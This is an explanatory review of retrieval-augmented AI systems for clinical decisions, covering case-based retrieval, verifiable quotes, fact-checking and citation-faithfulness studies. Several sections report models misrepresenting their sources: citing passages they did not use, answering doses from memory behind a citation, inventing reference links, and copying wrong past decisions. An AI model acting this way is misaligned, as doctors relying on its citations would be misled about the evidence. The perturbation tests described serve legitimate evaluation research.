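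HemaGuide searches only patients with the same kind of blood cancer, unless the diagnosis is still uncertain, in which case it searches every disease group. It discards any case with a cosine similarity below 0.7, and a language model then picks the patients with the closest treatment histories from those left. The researchers chose 0.7 by trial and did not formally calibrate it, so nobody knows how clinically similar a case must be to meet it. Still, a threshold allows the search to return no cases if none are similar enough. The pneumonia system instead takes the five most similar patients, and with only about 160 in its training set, the fifth may not be very similar.

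The model then receives the closest cases and what the doctors did. Ideally it would also receive each patient's outcome. HemaGuide includes follow-up data in its case base and instructs the model to look for outcomes as well as treatments. The pneumonia system shows the model which antibiotics each patient received, but its summaries do not cover whether the patient recovered.

Finally, the answer can cite a case by number. In an example from Garza and colleagues, the patient is a 65-year-old man with osteoarthritis and chronic back pain. The search returns the records of two men in their sixties with similar pain, and both include a recommendation of 650 mg of acetaminophen every six hours as needed. The model's answer repeats that recommendation word for word. A citation to either case would be accurate, but it would not show whether anything else influenced the answer.

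In HemaGuide, the link from recommendation to case is less direct. One model call condenses the retrieved cases into a summary of what they have in common, and another writes the recommendation from that summary. Because the summary may have changed something, an auditor has to check any statement about "similar patients" against the cases themselves. The auditor can do this because the system logs which cases it retrieved and how similar they were.

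### Blood cancers outside the guidelines

Many hospitals take difficult cancer cases to a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a treatment. HemaGuide's case base contains more than 2,000 of these discussions, held at Heidelberg University Hospital in 2024 and 2025. Its builders deliberately included many patients with rare diseases and many whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment.

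A language model first decides how to handle each new patient. If an established guideline covers the question, the system supplies that guideline as a flowchart and the model follows it step by step. If the patient's situation is unusual, the system also retrieves similar cases, research papers and conference reports. For patients with genetic test results, a separate process interprets their mutations.

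Zoller and colleagues ran 15 patients through eleven versions of the system, five patients for each route, to find out which parts mattered. Two haematologists scored every recommendation out of 10 for how well it matched the tumour board's decision on drugs, the aim of treatment, and the dosing and handling of risks. They counted 8 or more as agreement. The recommendations from the model on its own met this threshold for none of the 15 patients, and those from the full system met it for 13.

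With guideline flowcharts alone, the system agreed with the board on all five patients whom guidelines covered, but on only one of the five who needed more than a guideline. A version with past cases, a literature search and the extra text preparation agreed on four of those five. This is encouraging for precedents, but the evidence is thin because each patient accounts for 20 percentage points and the literature search may explain part of the improvement.

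The larger tests measured the whole system. HemaGuide agreed with the tumour board on 454 of 555 patients (81.8%) at a second hospital, in Munich. In a one-month trial at Heidelberg, where the doctors did not see its output, it agreed on 53 of 64 (82.8%). Many of these patients presumably had standard guideline treatments, so the figures don't show how well the system uses precedents. In about half the disagreements, HemaGuide chose a different drug regimen that the guidelines also allow. Agreement with a board is also an imperfect measure of a good decision, because boards differ from one another and there is little data linking their recommendations to patient outcomes.

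### Antibiotics for pneumonia

The pneumonia study comes closer to isolating the effect of past cases. Zhang and colleagues used records from 331 patients at two hospitals in Beijing. The model, DeepSeek-V3, could receive the cases of the five most similar patients, facts from a graph built from treatment guidelines, and rules written by doctors, for example on kidney function. The graph linked drugs to diseases, contraindications and dose adjustments. The researchers tested every combination of the three sources on 70 patients.

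Each answer received an F1 score, which combines the share of recommended drugs that were correct with the share of correct drugs that the system recommended. If the reference treatment has two drugs and the system names both plus a third, these shares are 2/3 and 1, and F1 is 0.8. The stricter version also required the dose, frequency and route to match.

| What the model received besides the patient's data | F1, choice of drug | F1, drug and dose |
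|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Similar cases | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Guideline graph | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Doctors' rules | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Guideline graph and rules | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Similar cases and guideline graph | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Similar cases and rules | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.81 | 0.75 |

When each component was added alone, past cases helped about as much as the guideline graph and less than the rules. But when each was added last, cases helped most, raising the score for drug and dose from 0.59 to 0.75. The 95% confidence intervals for those scores barely overlap, so the gain is probably real. Adding the guideline graph last raised the score from 0.71 to 0.75, which could easily be chance with 70 patients. The guideline may also have been in the model's training data already, since it was public and one edition dated from 2016.

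At the second hospital, with 98 patients, the full system scored 0.85 for drug and dose and the model alone scored 0.31. The full system added all three sources at once, and the patients there had simpler prescriptions. Doctors reviewed 45 of the system's errors and judged 43 of them safe but not the best choice. The other two were potentially unsafe because the system gave too little weight to liver or kidney function. Retrieving a similar case is a poor safeguard against that kind of error, because two patients with nearly the same pneumonia can have very different kidney function.

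### Diagnosing rare diseases

Doctors often need a precedent to diagnose a rare disease. A general practitioner may never have seen the disease, but a published report may describe a patient with the same unusual combination of symptoms. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRare, which searches the web, medical databases and a bank of 67,795 cases. About 73% of the cases come from published literature, and the rest come from public datasets and a hospital in Shanghai.

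DeepRare translates the patient's symptoms into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary. It finds the 50 cases with the most similar lists of terms and reranks them, and a small language model discards those that look irrelevant. The main model then proposes diagnoses and looks up each one. If it rules them all out, it starts again with a wider search.

Across seven public datasets, DeepRare ranked the correct diagnosis first for 57% of patients on average, compared with 33% for the next-best method. In a separate comparison on 163 patients, it was correct for 64%, while five experienced specialists averaged 55%. The specialists could use search engines but received only a standardised list of each patient's symptoms, which is less information than a doctor normally has.

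An appendix to the paper isolates the case search. This table shows how often the top diagnosis was correct:

| Test patients | Model alone | With case search | Full DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME: 40 from published papers | 2.5% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| RAMEDIS: 624 uploaded by researchers | 35.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% |
| LIRICAL: 370 from published papers | 31.1% | 41.4% | 51.6% |
| HMS: 88 from a German outpatient clinic | 47.7% | 47.7% | 54.5% |
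| Xinhua: about 150 whose diseases are not in the case bank | 26.1% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

The gains are very large for MME and RAMEDIS, and Zhao and colleagues explain that the case bank contains patients very similar to those in the two sets. They removed identical cases, but the 624 RAMEDIS patients have only 74 diseases between them, which makes a close match more likely. In the German clinic, case search did not improve the top diagnosis. It helped a little even with the Shanghai patients, a deliberately hard test, because it found diseases with similar symptoms. A hospital's results would probably fall between these, depending on how many patients like its own are in the bank.

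The researchers also had ten rare-disease doctors check the references for 180 patients, with three doctors reviewing each patient. On average, they rated 95.4% of the references as accurate, meaning reliable and directly relevant to the diagnosis. This is a good result for the choice of sources, but the paper's abstract overstates it as 95.4% agreement on the system's reasoning chains. The doctors rated the references, not each step of the reasoning. Some of the rejected references had made-up web addresses, and others were irrelevant because the diagnosis was wrong.

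DeepRare follows a workflow that its builders designed. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to decide when to search and what to search for. Their system, Deep-DxSearch, can look up more than 16,000 disease profiles, match the patient against over 150,000 patient records, search the medical literature, or stop and give a diagnosis. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The reward depended on both the diagnosis and the quality of the search.

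Deep-DxSearch's first diagnosis was correct for 42.2% of patients with common diseases. GPT-4o's was correct for 18.8% without the libraries and 24.0% with them, so access added only about five points for a model not trained to search them. Deep-DxSearch runs on a different model, MedGemma-27B, so training does not explain all of the remaining gap. A fairer comparison is with a version of Deep-DxSearch that was rewarded only for correct diagnoses. Rewarding good searches as well raised accuracy by 13.7 points. In a separate test with 150 real patients, doctors' accuracy rose from 45.6% to 69.1% with the system's help. All of these comparisons cover the three libraries together, so they do not show how much the patient records contributed.

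### What a past case can support

A past case is better evidence for a diagnosis than for a treatment. If a genetic test confirmed the earlier patient's disease, the case shows that the disease can cause those symptoms, but the new patient may have a different disease that looks the same. Three specialists reviewed 200 patients DeepRare had misdiagnosed and found that for 38.5% of them, the system had picked a disease that closely resembles the correct one.

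A treatment record shows what the doctors did, which need not be what worked. Collecting more cases does not solve this, because doctors choose treatments partly by how ill the patient is. Suppose a hospital has treated 400 people for pneumonia with either a narrow antibiotic, which kills few kinds of bacteria, or a broad one, which kills many (these numbers are invented):

| | Narrow antibiotic | Broad antibiotic |
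|---|---|---|
| Mild pneumonia | 18 of 180 died (10%) | 1 of 20 died (5%) |
| Severe pneumonia | 10 of 20 died (50%) | 54 of 180 died (30%) |
| All patients | 28 of 200 died (14%) | 55 of 200 died (27.5%) |

The broad antibiotic did better in both groups, but patients who received it died about twice as often overall because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest. A model that compared outcomes across the whole case base would recommend the wrong drug.

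Retrieval can reduce this problem by finding patients who are equally ill, if the record shows how ill they were and the embedding reflects it. But this leaves too few cases to compare. If the system retrieves five mild cases treated with the narrow drug, there is a 59% chance that all five survived, compared with 77% for the broad drug. The model would therefore see five survivors most of the time with either drug.

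A hospital's prescribing habits can also distort the results. In the pneumonia study, two doctors reviewed the records and decided on the reference treatments, but they started from what the hospital had prescribed. The past cases came from the same hospital. Quinolones, one class of antibiotic, made up 53% of the antibiotics in the test set, so a system could score well just by picking up this preference from the cases. Some of the improvement from similar cases may therefore come from imitating the hospital's prescribing rather than from choosing better treatments. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their reference answers as an absolute standard.

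HemaGuide's results in Munich are somewhat reassuring on this point. The system used Heidelberg's cases and flowcharts without adjustment, and agreed with the Munich board about as often as with Heidelberg's own. But both boards are at German university hospitals with access to much the same drugs. A clinic that cannot get the newest treatments would find many of the precedents useless.

Past cases also become outdated when practice changes. Builders can replace an outdated guideline, and HemaGuide compares its flowcharts with the publishers' websites and alerts users to updates, but nobody publishes updates to past cases. If the recommended dose on the apixaban label changed tomorrow, hundreds of records with the old dose would remain in a hospital's case base, and they would outnumber those with the new dose for months. Bacteria also become resistant to antibiotics, so a drug that worked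 for a similar patient in 2020 may fail today.

The main practical obstacle is that medical records are private. Zoller and colleagues replaced the patient identities in their case base with codes and ran HemaGuide on the hospital's own computers, so that no patient's record went to an outside company. To test commercial models, they wrote new cases that posed the same clinical problems, with altered dates and invented genetic findings. They changed ages only slightly and never across a threshold that affects treatment. These precautions protect patients but limit who can check a citation. An auditor in Heidelberg may be able to trace a recommendation to the stored case, but the patient or a doctor in another city cannot open it.

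Published cases avoid this problem, and most of DeepRare's bank consists of them. But in a sample answer from Zhao and colleagues, the first two references have web addresses, while the third is labelled "Similar case" and has only a short description with no link, so a doctor has to rely on the system's description of that case.

### When the recorded decision is wrong

Case bases also contain mistakes, such as the 5 mg dose for the 81-year-old. How much harm they do depends on whether the model copies the recorded decision or works out the answer from the rules. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, using refund, warranty and claim requests rather than medical decisions. The set-up is similar, since the model reads a written policy and some past cases before deciding a new one.

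The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, from companies such as Airbnb and Apple, and wrote 310 requests. They kept the 65 that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. For each of these, they wrote near-copies with a few facts changed, so that the policy clearly called for approval in some and denial in others. They showed the model three near-copies at a time and varied the facts and the recorded decisions separately.

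In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved the request three times out of six. The researchers then added three weak claims as past cases, including one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour. DeepSeek never approved the new request when these claims were recorded as denied, but approved it all six times when they were recorded as approved.

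Over all 65 requests, DeepSeek's approval rates were:

| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past facts call for approval | Past facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| No decision shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Switching the recorded decisions from "denied" to "approved" raised approvals by 33.6 points in the left column and 44.6 in the right, or 39.1 on average. The policy and the new request stayed the same throughout. In a separate run, telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide the outcome reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions at all reduced the effect less, to 29.1 points.

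The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. In the middle row, where the model saw no decisions, strong past claims led to fewer approvals than weak ones. Having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience compared with having none. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model may infer from the strong claims what the new claim lacks, or that strong claims may raise its standard for approval. Their data don't show which explanation is right.

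The researchers repeated the test with six other models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also shifted toward the recorded decisions, by 11 to 28 points. The largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no positive effect, and neither did the mid-sized GPT-6.1 Terra. With a second set of near-copies, Sol moved slightly away from the recorded decisions. But the facts of the past cases shifted all six models, by 13 to 41 points, so hiding the decisions does not make precedents harmless.

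In a final experiment, a keyword search chose the past cases from a store, as it would in a working system. Reversing every decision in the store moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points towards the wrong decisions, but caused no clear shift in the two large models, Opus and Sol. Three people had also judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone. Opus and Sol agreed with these verdicts less often when given correctly labelled past cases than when given none, by 19.7 and 15.4 points respectively.

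The effect could be smaller in medicine because the past cases in these tests were near-copies of the new request, and real patients are seldom so alike. When the researchers showed DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell to 6.3 points, an effect that may be due to chance. The tests also used only requests on which DeepSeek wavered, though hospitals consult precedents mainly for such close calls. Hospitals also have a privacy reason to run models on their own computers. These models are often smaller, and in these tests the smaller Claude and GPT models were the ones that copied past decisions.

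### Corrected, dated and contrasting cases

One remedy is to let a clinician correct each case before the system stores it. *Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic aid that does this for clinics in Uganda, running on a laptop without an internet connection. The clinician handles the revision step in Aamodt and Plaza's cycle. After each stage of a consultation, the clinician can save the model's output as it is, save a corrected version, or save nothing. The system marks which cases were corrected. When a similar patient comes in, it can offer the stored assessment instead of spending 40 to 60 seconds generating a new one.

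This should catch errors like the apixaban dose, if the clinician has time to look. In the clinics that Walusimbi and colleagues describe, one person may see 80 to 120 patients a day, and saving the output unchanged is quicker. A correction also records what the clinician believed during the consultation, before anyone knew the outcome. Aletheia protects privacy by never asking for a name or date of birth, which makes it hard to add the outcome later. The researchers tested the system without stored cases, so they did not measure whether corrected cases improve its answers.

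Aletheia also shows the date and origin of every stored assessment, and warns the user when a case is older than a set limit. Showing the origin matters because a clinician who sees the same advice twice may mistake a copy of the first answer for confirmation. The dates also help clinicians recognize advice based on superseded practice. A system could also hide treatment cases from before the latest guideline revision, although for a rare disease that might leave no cases to show.

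Another proposal is to show the model contrasting cases. If it is given the case of a patient who recovered on a drug, it should also be given a similar patient who got worse on it, or who did well without it. Garza and colleagues recommend something close to this, a varied set of cases, so that the model does not just repeat one treatment. A search that ranks by similarity alone will find such contrasts only by chance, so developers would have to search for them deliberately, and the records would need to include outcomes.

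Contrasting cases would at least show the doctor that the precedents disagree. Their effect on the model is harder to predict, given how the facts of past cases affected approvals in the refund experiments. A hospital could measure this effect with Yao and colleagues' method, by taking patients for whom the right treatment is a close call, showing the model the same precedents with the recorded treatment or outcome switched, and counting how often the recommendation changes. Yao and colleagues advise repeating such tests whenever the model changes, because even models from the same company reacted differently.

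## Tying each statement in an answer to its source

After a search returns guideline passages or past cases, the system has to show which of them supports each statement in the answer. It can put a citation number after the sentence or, for a closer link, include a quote that software compares with the source. A closer link saves the doctor time. But even an exact quote may support only part of the statement, and the model may have generated the statement from its training and only then searched for a source to cite.

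### Numbered markers

In the simplest design, the model writes the number of a passage after each statement. Software can turn the number into a link and confirm that the passage exists, but not that it's the right one. The model predicts the number the same way it predicts the words around it, so it can pick the wrong passage.

Markers also leave the doctor with much of the checking. A cited passage of several hundred words may contain only one relevant line, and it is often unclear which statements a marker covers. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4.1 mini recommended a diet, weight loss, a statin and a dietitian for a woman with diabetes, and put all five citations at the end of the answer. A doctor checking the statin advice might have to open all five.

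*MedCite* (2025) tested a design that reverses the order, in which the model writes the answer without citations and the system then finds sources in PubMed. The sources may fit well because the system can search for the specific claim in each sentence. But Wallat and colleagues class such citations as unfaithful by design, since a source found afterwards cannot have shaped the answer.

### Quotes that software can check

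A stricter system makes the model quote the supporting words from the source after each claim. Ordinary software then searches the cited section for each quote, which catches invented quotes without human review. The doctor can read the evidence next to the claim instead of opening another document.

The software needs to allow small differences between a quote and its source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues accept a quote that differs only in capitals, spacing, dashes and similar formatting, and one with an ellipsis if the pieces on either side appear in the section in the same order. The ellipsis rule is a little generous, since an ellipsis can leave out a condition, but only GPT-4.1 mini used it for more than about 2% of its quotes.

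A quote can match its source word for word and still support only part of a claim. Suppose an answer recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban twice daily for the 82-year-old patient because the patient is over 80 and weighs less than 60 kg. The model attaches a quote from the label that contains the dose but stops before the list of criteria. The quote supports the dose, but it doesn't show that age and weight are on the list or that two criteria are enough, so the doctor still has to open the label.

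### Fourteen models and four guidelines

Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured how often quotes fall short in this way. They used four guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association, covering blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. For each of 74 subsections, GPT-4o mini wrote a direct question, a question about a particular patient, and a question about how to discuss a choice with a patient, giving 222 questions in total.

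A model selected the relevant sections, and all fourteen models answered from that same selection, so differences in search cannot explain differences between the models. The prompt called for two or three sentences, with a short verbatim quote after every clinical claim.

Each claim then went through three checks. The first was whether it had a citation, and the second was whether at least one of its quotes appeared in the cited section. For the third, DeepSeek V4 Flash used the question, the claim and the valid quotes to assess whether the quotes alone supported every point of the claim. The percentages below are shares of all the claims each model made. The last column includes claims for which a later search found better quotes.

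| Model | Claims | Has a citation | Has a valid quote | Fully supported | With better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 535 | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 581 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
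| GPT-5.4 mini | 433 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 522 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 657 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 724 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 631 | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
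| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Three small models had trouble with the format, leaving claims without citations or altering their quotes. Only 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes matched the source. The other eleven models had a valid quote for at least 90% of their claims, but even the best four fully supported only 72% to 78% of their claims.

The drop is steepest for some very capable models. Claude Opus 5 gave a valid quote for 98.0% of its 658 claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%, or 244 claims. The judge found partial support for another 399 claims and no support for two. In 347 of these 401 cases, the claim added something that the quote did not mention. For example, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, starting at 12 weeks, to lower the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that raises blood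 pressure. The quote included the dose and the purpose but not when to start.

In another 40 cases, Opus 5 made a recommendation sound stronger or more certain than the quote did. These cases are fewer but arguably worse, because the claim misstates how sure the guideline panel was. The doctor can still compare the claim with the quote, since both are on the screen.

### Missing evidence or missing quotes

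When a claim is only partly supported, the model may have invented the rest or copied too little of the source text. To find out which, Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each partly supported claim that contained an addition, along with all the sections the original model had read, and asked it to copy out passages that would support the whole claim. It found such passages for 316 of 345 claims from Opus 5. Adding the original 244 brings the total to 560 of 658 claims, or 85.1%.

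So most of what Opus 5 wrote was in the guidelines it had read, and it scored low mainly because of how it quoted them. Long sentences are part of the cause, since they make more points that need support. About half of Opus 5's quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But length doesn't explain the whole gap, because even among claims under 25 words, Opus 5's quotes gave full support 59% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4's.

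The prompt contributed too, because it asked for a short passage. When the researchers asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim, the quotes became 27% longer across the fourteen models. Full support rose to 54.0% of claims for Opus 5 and 88.6% for GPT-5 mini. Some of the gain for Opus 5 may be chance, since two repeats of the original test found full support for about 43% of its claims instead of 37%. Still, a builder who wants usable quotes should ask for complete ones, although this gives the doctor more to read.

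The 85.1% figure is probably somewhat too high, because DeepSeek V4 Flash both found the new quotes and judged them sufficient, and the software confirmed only that they were verbatim. Finding the evidence in those sections also does not prove that Opus 5 took the claim from them, since its training data may have already covered aspirin in pregnancy.

### A model as judge

All these percentages depend on a model's judgement of what counts as full support. Two of the researchers checked that judgement by labelling 70 claims and their quotes without seeing the model's labels. One agreed with the model on 91% of the claims and the other on 89%. Both accepted all 30 claims that the model had labelled fully supported, and they were more lenient than the model wherever they disagreed with it. This is reassuring, though the sample was small and both researchers had worked on the study.

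The numbers can still change a lot with a different judge. Grok 4.3 was much stricter than DeepSeek V4 Flash. Among claims with a valid quote, switching to Grok lowered the share with full support from 73.5% to 53.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 37.8% to 29.6% for Opus 5. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the study is a better guide to which models quote well than to the exact share of claims a doctor could verify.

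The judge also could not check whether the advice was right, so an answer that quoted a superseded guideline in full would pass. The questions favoured the models, because GPT-4o mini had written each one from a section that contained the answer.

### Splitting the answer into facts

Some systems check the finished answer instead, one fact at a time. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built one on guidelines for prostate and breast cancer. An atomic fact is the smallest statement that someone can check on its own. The system works in five steps, each of which uses a language model:

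1. Write an answer from the seven passages closest to the question.
2. Split the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. Retrieve seven new passages for each fact and mark the fact true or false.
4. Rewrite the false facts and check them again, up to three times.
5. Rewrite the answer with the corrected facts.

The main advantage is the new search in step 3. If the first search returned only the apixaban dosing rule and the model added a remark about ketoconazole from memory, the system would run a separate search for that remark and could find the interaction warning. The system treats patient details in the question as true, so it doesn't reject the patient's age just because no guideline mentions it.

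People with medical training checked the results for 215 questions, using GPT-4o as the model:

| Questions | False facts caught | Facts marked false that really were | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real tumour board cases | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
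| 65 on neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The first row makes the system look better than it is, because the researchers had adjusted it on those questions. On the other three sets, it missed about half of the false facts. The tumour board result is more encouraging. The guidelines had no ready-made answer for these patients, so the first drafts had more to correct. However, only one person, under supervision, rated the changes.

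The 80% detection rate for hallucinations in the paper's abstract was measured with another model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions. With GPT-4o, the system caught 50%, 38% and 25% of hallucinations on the first three sets. These percentages are based on only a handful of cases, since at most 2% of the facts were hallucinations.

Fact-checking an answer against guidelines also may not always be the best way to improve it. The researchers compared it with self-refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. On an automated test of guideline adherence, GPT-4o gained 1.1 points from fact-checking and 2.9 from self-refine. The small Llama 3.2 3B gained 4.4 from fact-checking and 0.8 from self-refine, a result relevant to hospitals that run small models on their own computers.

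Fact-checking, however, links facts to sources, which self-refine doesn't do. In a test of these links, GPT-4o's first choice was the correct passage for 75% of facts, and its top three choices included the correct passage for 92%. A doctor who opened only the first link would therefore reach the wrong passage about a quarter of the time. The whole process also uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

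Splitting an answer into separate statements can lose the reasoning that connects them. For example, the wrong answer "5 mg twice daily, because the creatinine is normal" could be split into "the usual dose of apixaban is 5 mg twice daily" and "the patient's creatinine is normal". Both statements are true and would pass the check, because neither contains the mistaken inference from normal creatinine to that dose.

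### A small model for checking support

Checking every claim with a frontier model is expensive, so some researchers train a small model for the task. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one with three billion parameters. It reads a claim alongside a paper's title and abstract, then returns a score from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement) with a short explanation.

Training it took 1.5 million examples, far more than people could label. GPT-4o mini generated two claims from each of a million PubMed abstracts, one that the abstract supported and one that it refuted. A search engine then found related articles for every claim, and three larger models voted on whether each article supported the claim. On a sample of 100, the resulting labels matched a consensus of three human annotators 74 times, while the annotators' own first labels matched it 54, 57 and 69 times.

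The researchers tested two versions of Med-V1 on 14,274 pairs of claims and articles from five existing datasets. Both were correct about 73% of the time, compared with about 51% for the same models before training. GPT-5 and other large models scored between 72% and 74%. Real accuracy may be higher for all of them. Two annotators reviewed 200 of Med-V1's answers marked wrong and found that in about 70% of cases the answer was acceptable or the claim was badly written.

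Med-V1's low cost makes large audits possible, and Jin and colleagues ran it on about 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. It classified 54% of the sources as at least partly supporting the statement they were cited for, and about 5%, or 2,700, as contradicting it. Two people reviewed 100 of the supposed contradictions and confirmed 32. One guideline stated that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but it cited a pilot trial that found no lasting benefit. A retrieval system that quoted this guideline accurately would still pass the error on to the doctor.

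Med-V1 raises two false alarms for every real error, so it is useful for deciding what people should check but can't replace them. Some false alarms arose because Med-V1 reads only abstracts, while the supporting result may be in the full paper. It also doesn't assess the quality of the evidence, so a claim that rests on a tiny trial can score +2.

### Citing a passage the model did not use

Every method so far compares a statement with a source, so none tests citation faithfulness, or whether the model used that source. *RAG-X* (2026), a set of diagnostic tests for medical systems, classed 33.9% of one system's responses as ungrounded "lucky guesses".

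*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), the study by Kim and colleagues that found few of the retrieved passages relevant, offers similar hints. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 97.1% of its statements were factual, compared with 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. An irrelevant passage can hardly have supplied those facts, so most of them probably came from the model's training.

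Researchers can test citations directly by changing the passages and checking whether the model's statements or citations change. Wallat and colleagues set out two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or base it on something else. If someone adds irrelevant text elsewhere, the citation should stay the same.

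They tested the second condition on Command R+, a large model trained to answer with citations. After they copied a few words of its answer into a passage that it had retrieved but not cited, it cited that passage 57% of the time. With a random passage, the rate was 12%.

Khan and Bhuyan, whose smaller model followed planted words far less often, added a control in which they ran the same question without the planted words. The control showed how this kind of test can mislead. When the model was already citing a passage for another statement, it cited that passage every time without the planted words and in 79% to 90% of cases with them, so the high rate does not show that the planted words caused the citations. For passages that the model had not cited before, the control did not change the results.

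Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. These models' citations were no more faithful than those of the model they started from. In medicine, *MedAgent-R1* (2026) found that a model given this kind of training kept the citation format, but 31.8% of its claims had no citation or had only citations that did not support them.

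### Altering the passage and asking again

An obvious way to test whether a model used a passage is to remove the passage and repeat the question. This shows how much the answer depends on the passage, but not where the answer came from. If the model gives the same drug dose both times, it apparently didn't need the passage, but it may still have taken the dose from there the first time and from another passage, or its memory, the second time.

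Changing a fact in the retrieved passages can show whether a model uses them. If every passage is altered to give the reduced apixaban dose as 3.5 mg instead of 2.5 mg, a model that answers 3.5 mg is using the passages, while one that answers 2.5 mg is relying on what it learned in training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran this test on six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, altering dates and other numbers in the passages for 800 general-knowledge questions.

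The models kept the original value for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the researchers could classify. Within one family of models, the rate tended to rise with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the remembered claims still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages, so readers could not tell the two apart by whether a claim had a citation.

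The rates depend on the test. For one mid-sized model, the rate rose from 4.6% when the researchers moved a date by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. An early version of the test mistakenly produced rates about twice as high, because the researchers had changed the text of each passage but not its title, where the model could still read the original value.

The same mid-sized model could give the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims. When given passages, it still answered from memory for 13.2% of those claims, compared with 2.9% of the 205 it could not answer unaided. If the same pattern holds in medicine, the risk is highest for common drugs, because models recall facts about them most reliably.

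Abbas and colleagues also tried four automatic support checkers on these answers, and none separated remembered claims from the others better than chance. They argue that this is inevitable because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. That is true in ordinary use, but in this test the altered passages no longer contained the remembered value, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch. The result also suggests that these checkers are poor at comparing numbers, which is a serious weakness if they are used to check doses.

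In about a quarter of cases, the largest model's answer included both the altered value and the value learned in training, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. A doctor would probably find that more useful than either value alone.

### Altered doses, trials and guidelines

Similar tests on medical text have measured models' answers, but not which passage they cited. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) included 249 questions about drug doses, each with a page from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. The researchers multiplied the dose on the page by factors from 0.1 to 10. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the page gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page and corrected this to 30 mg when given it. When the researchers changed the dose on the page to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 3, 12 or 300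 mg, the model went back to 20 mg.

The pattern held across all six subjects in the study, from drug doses to sports records. The further the altered value was from a model's answer from memory, the less often the model used it. This protects against misprints, but it could also keep a model from using a genuine revision if the new dose is very different from the old one. With unaltered, correct pages, the six models, all from 2024 or earlier, kept a wrong answer from memory only 4% to 7% of the time.

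Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, found that models followed the text they were given too readily. They took 203 questions about treatments, each with reports of clinical trials, and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models mostly answered as if the trials were real. When the treatment was replaced with a SIM card, one model reasoned that it might be a flat, absorbable material. Asking the models to be sceptical helped only a little. An answer can be faithful to its source and still be absurd, so a system that enforces faithfulness depends entirely on what is in its library.

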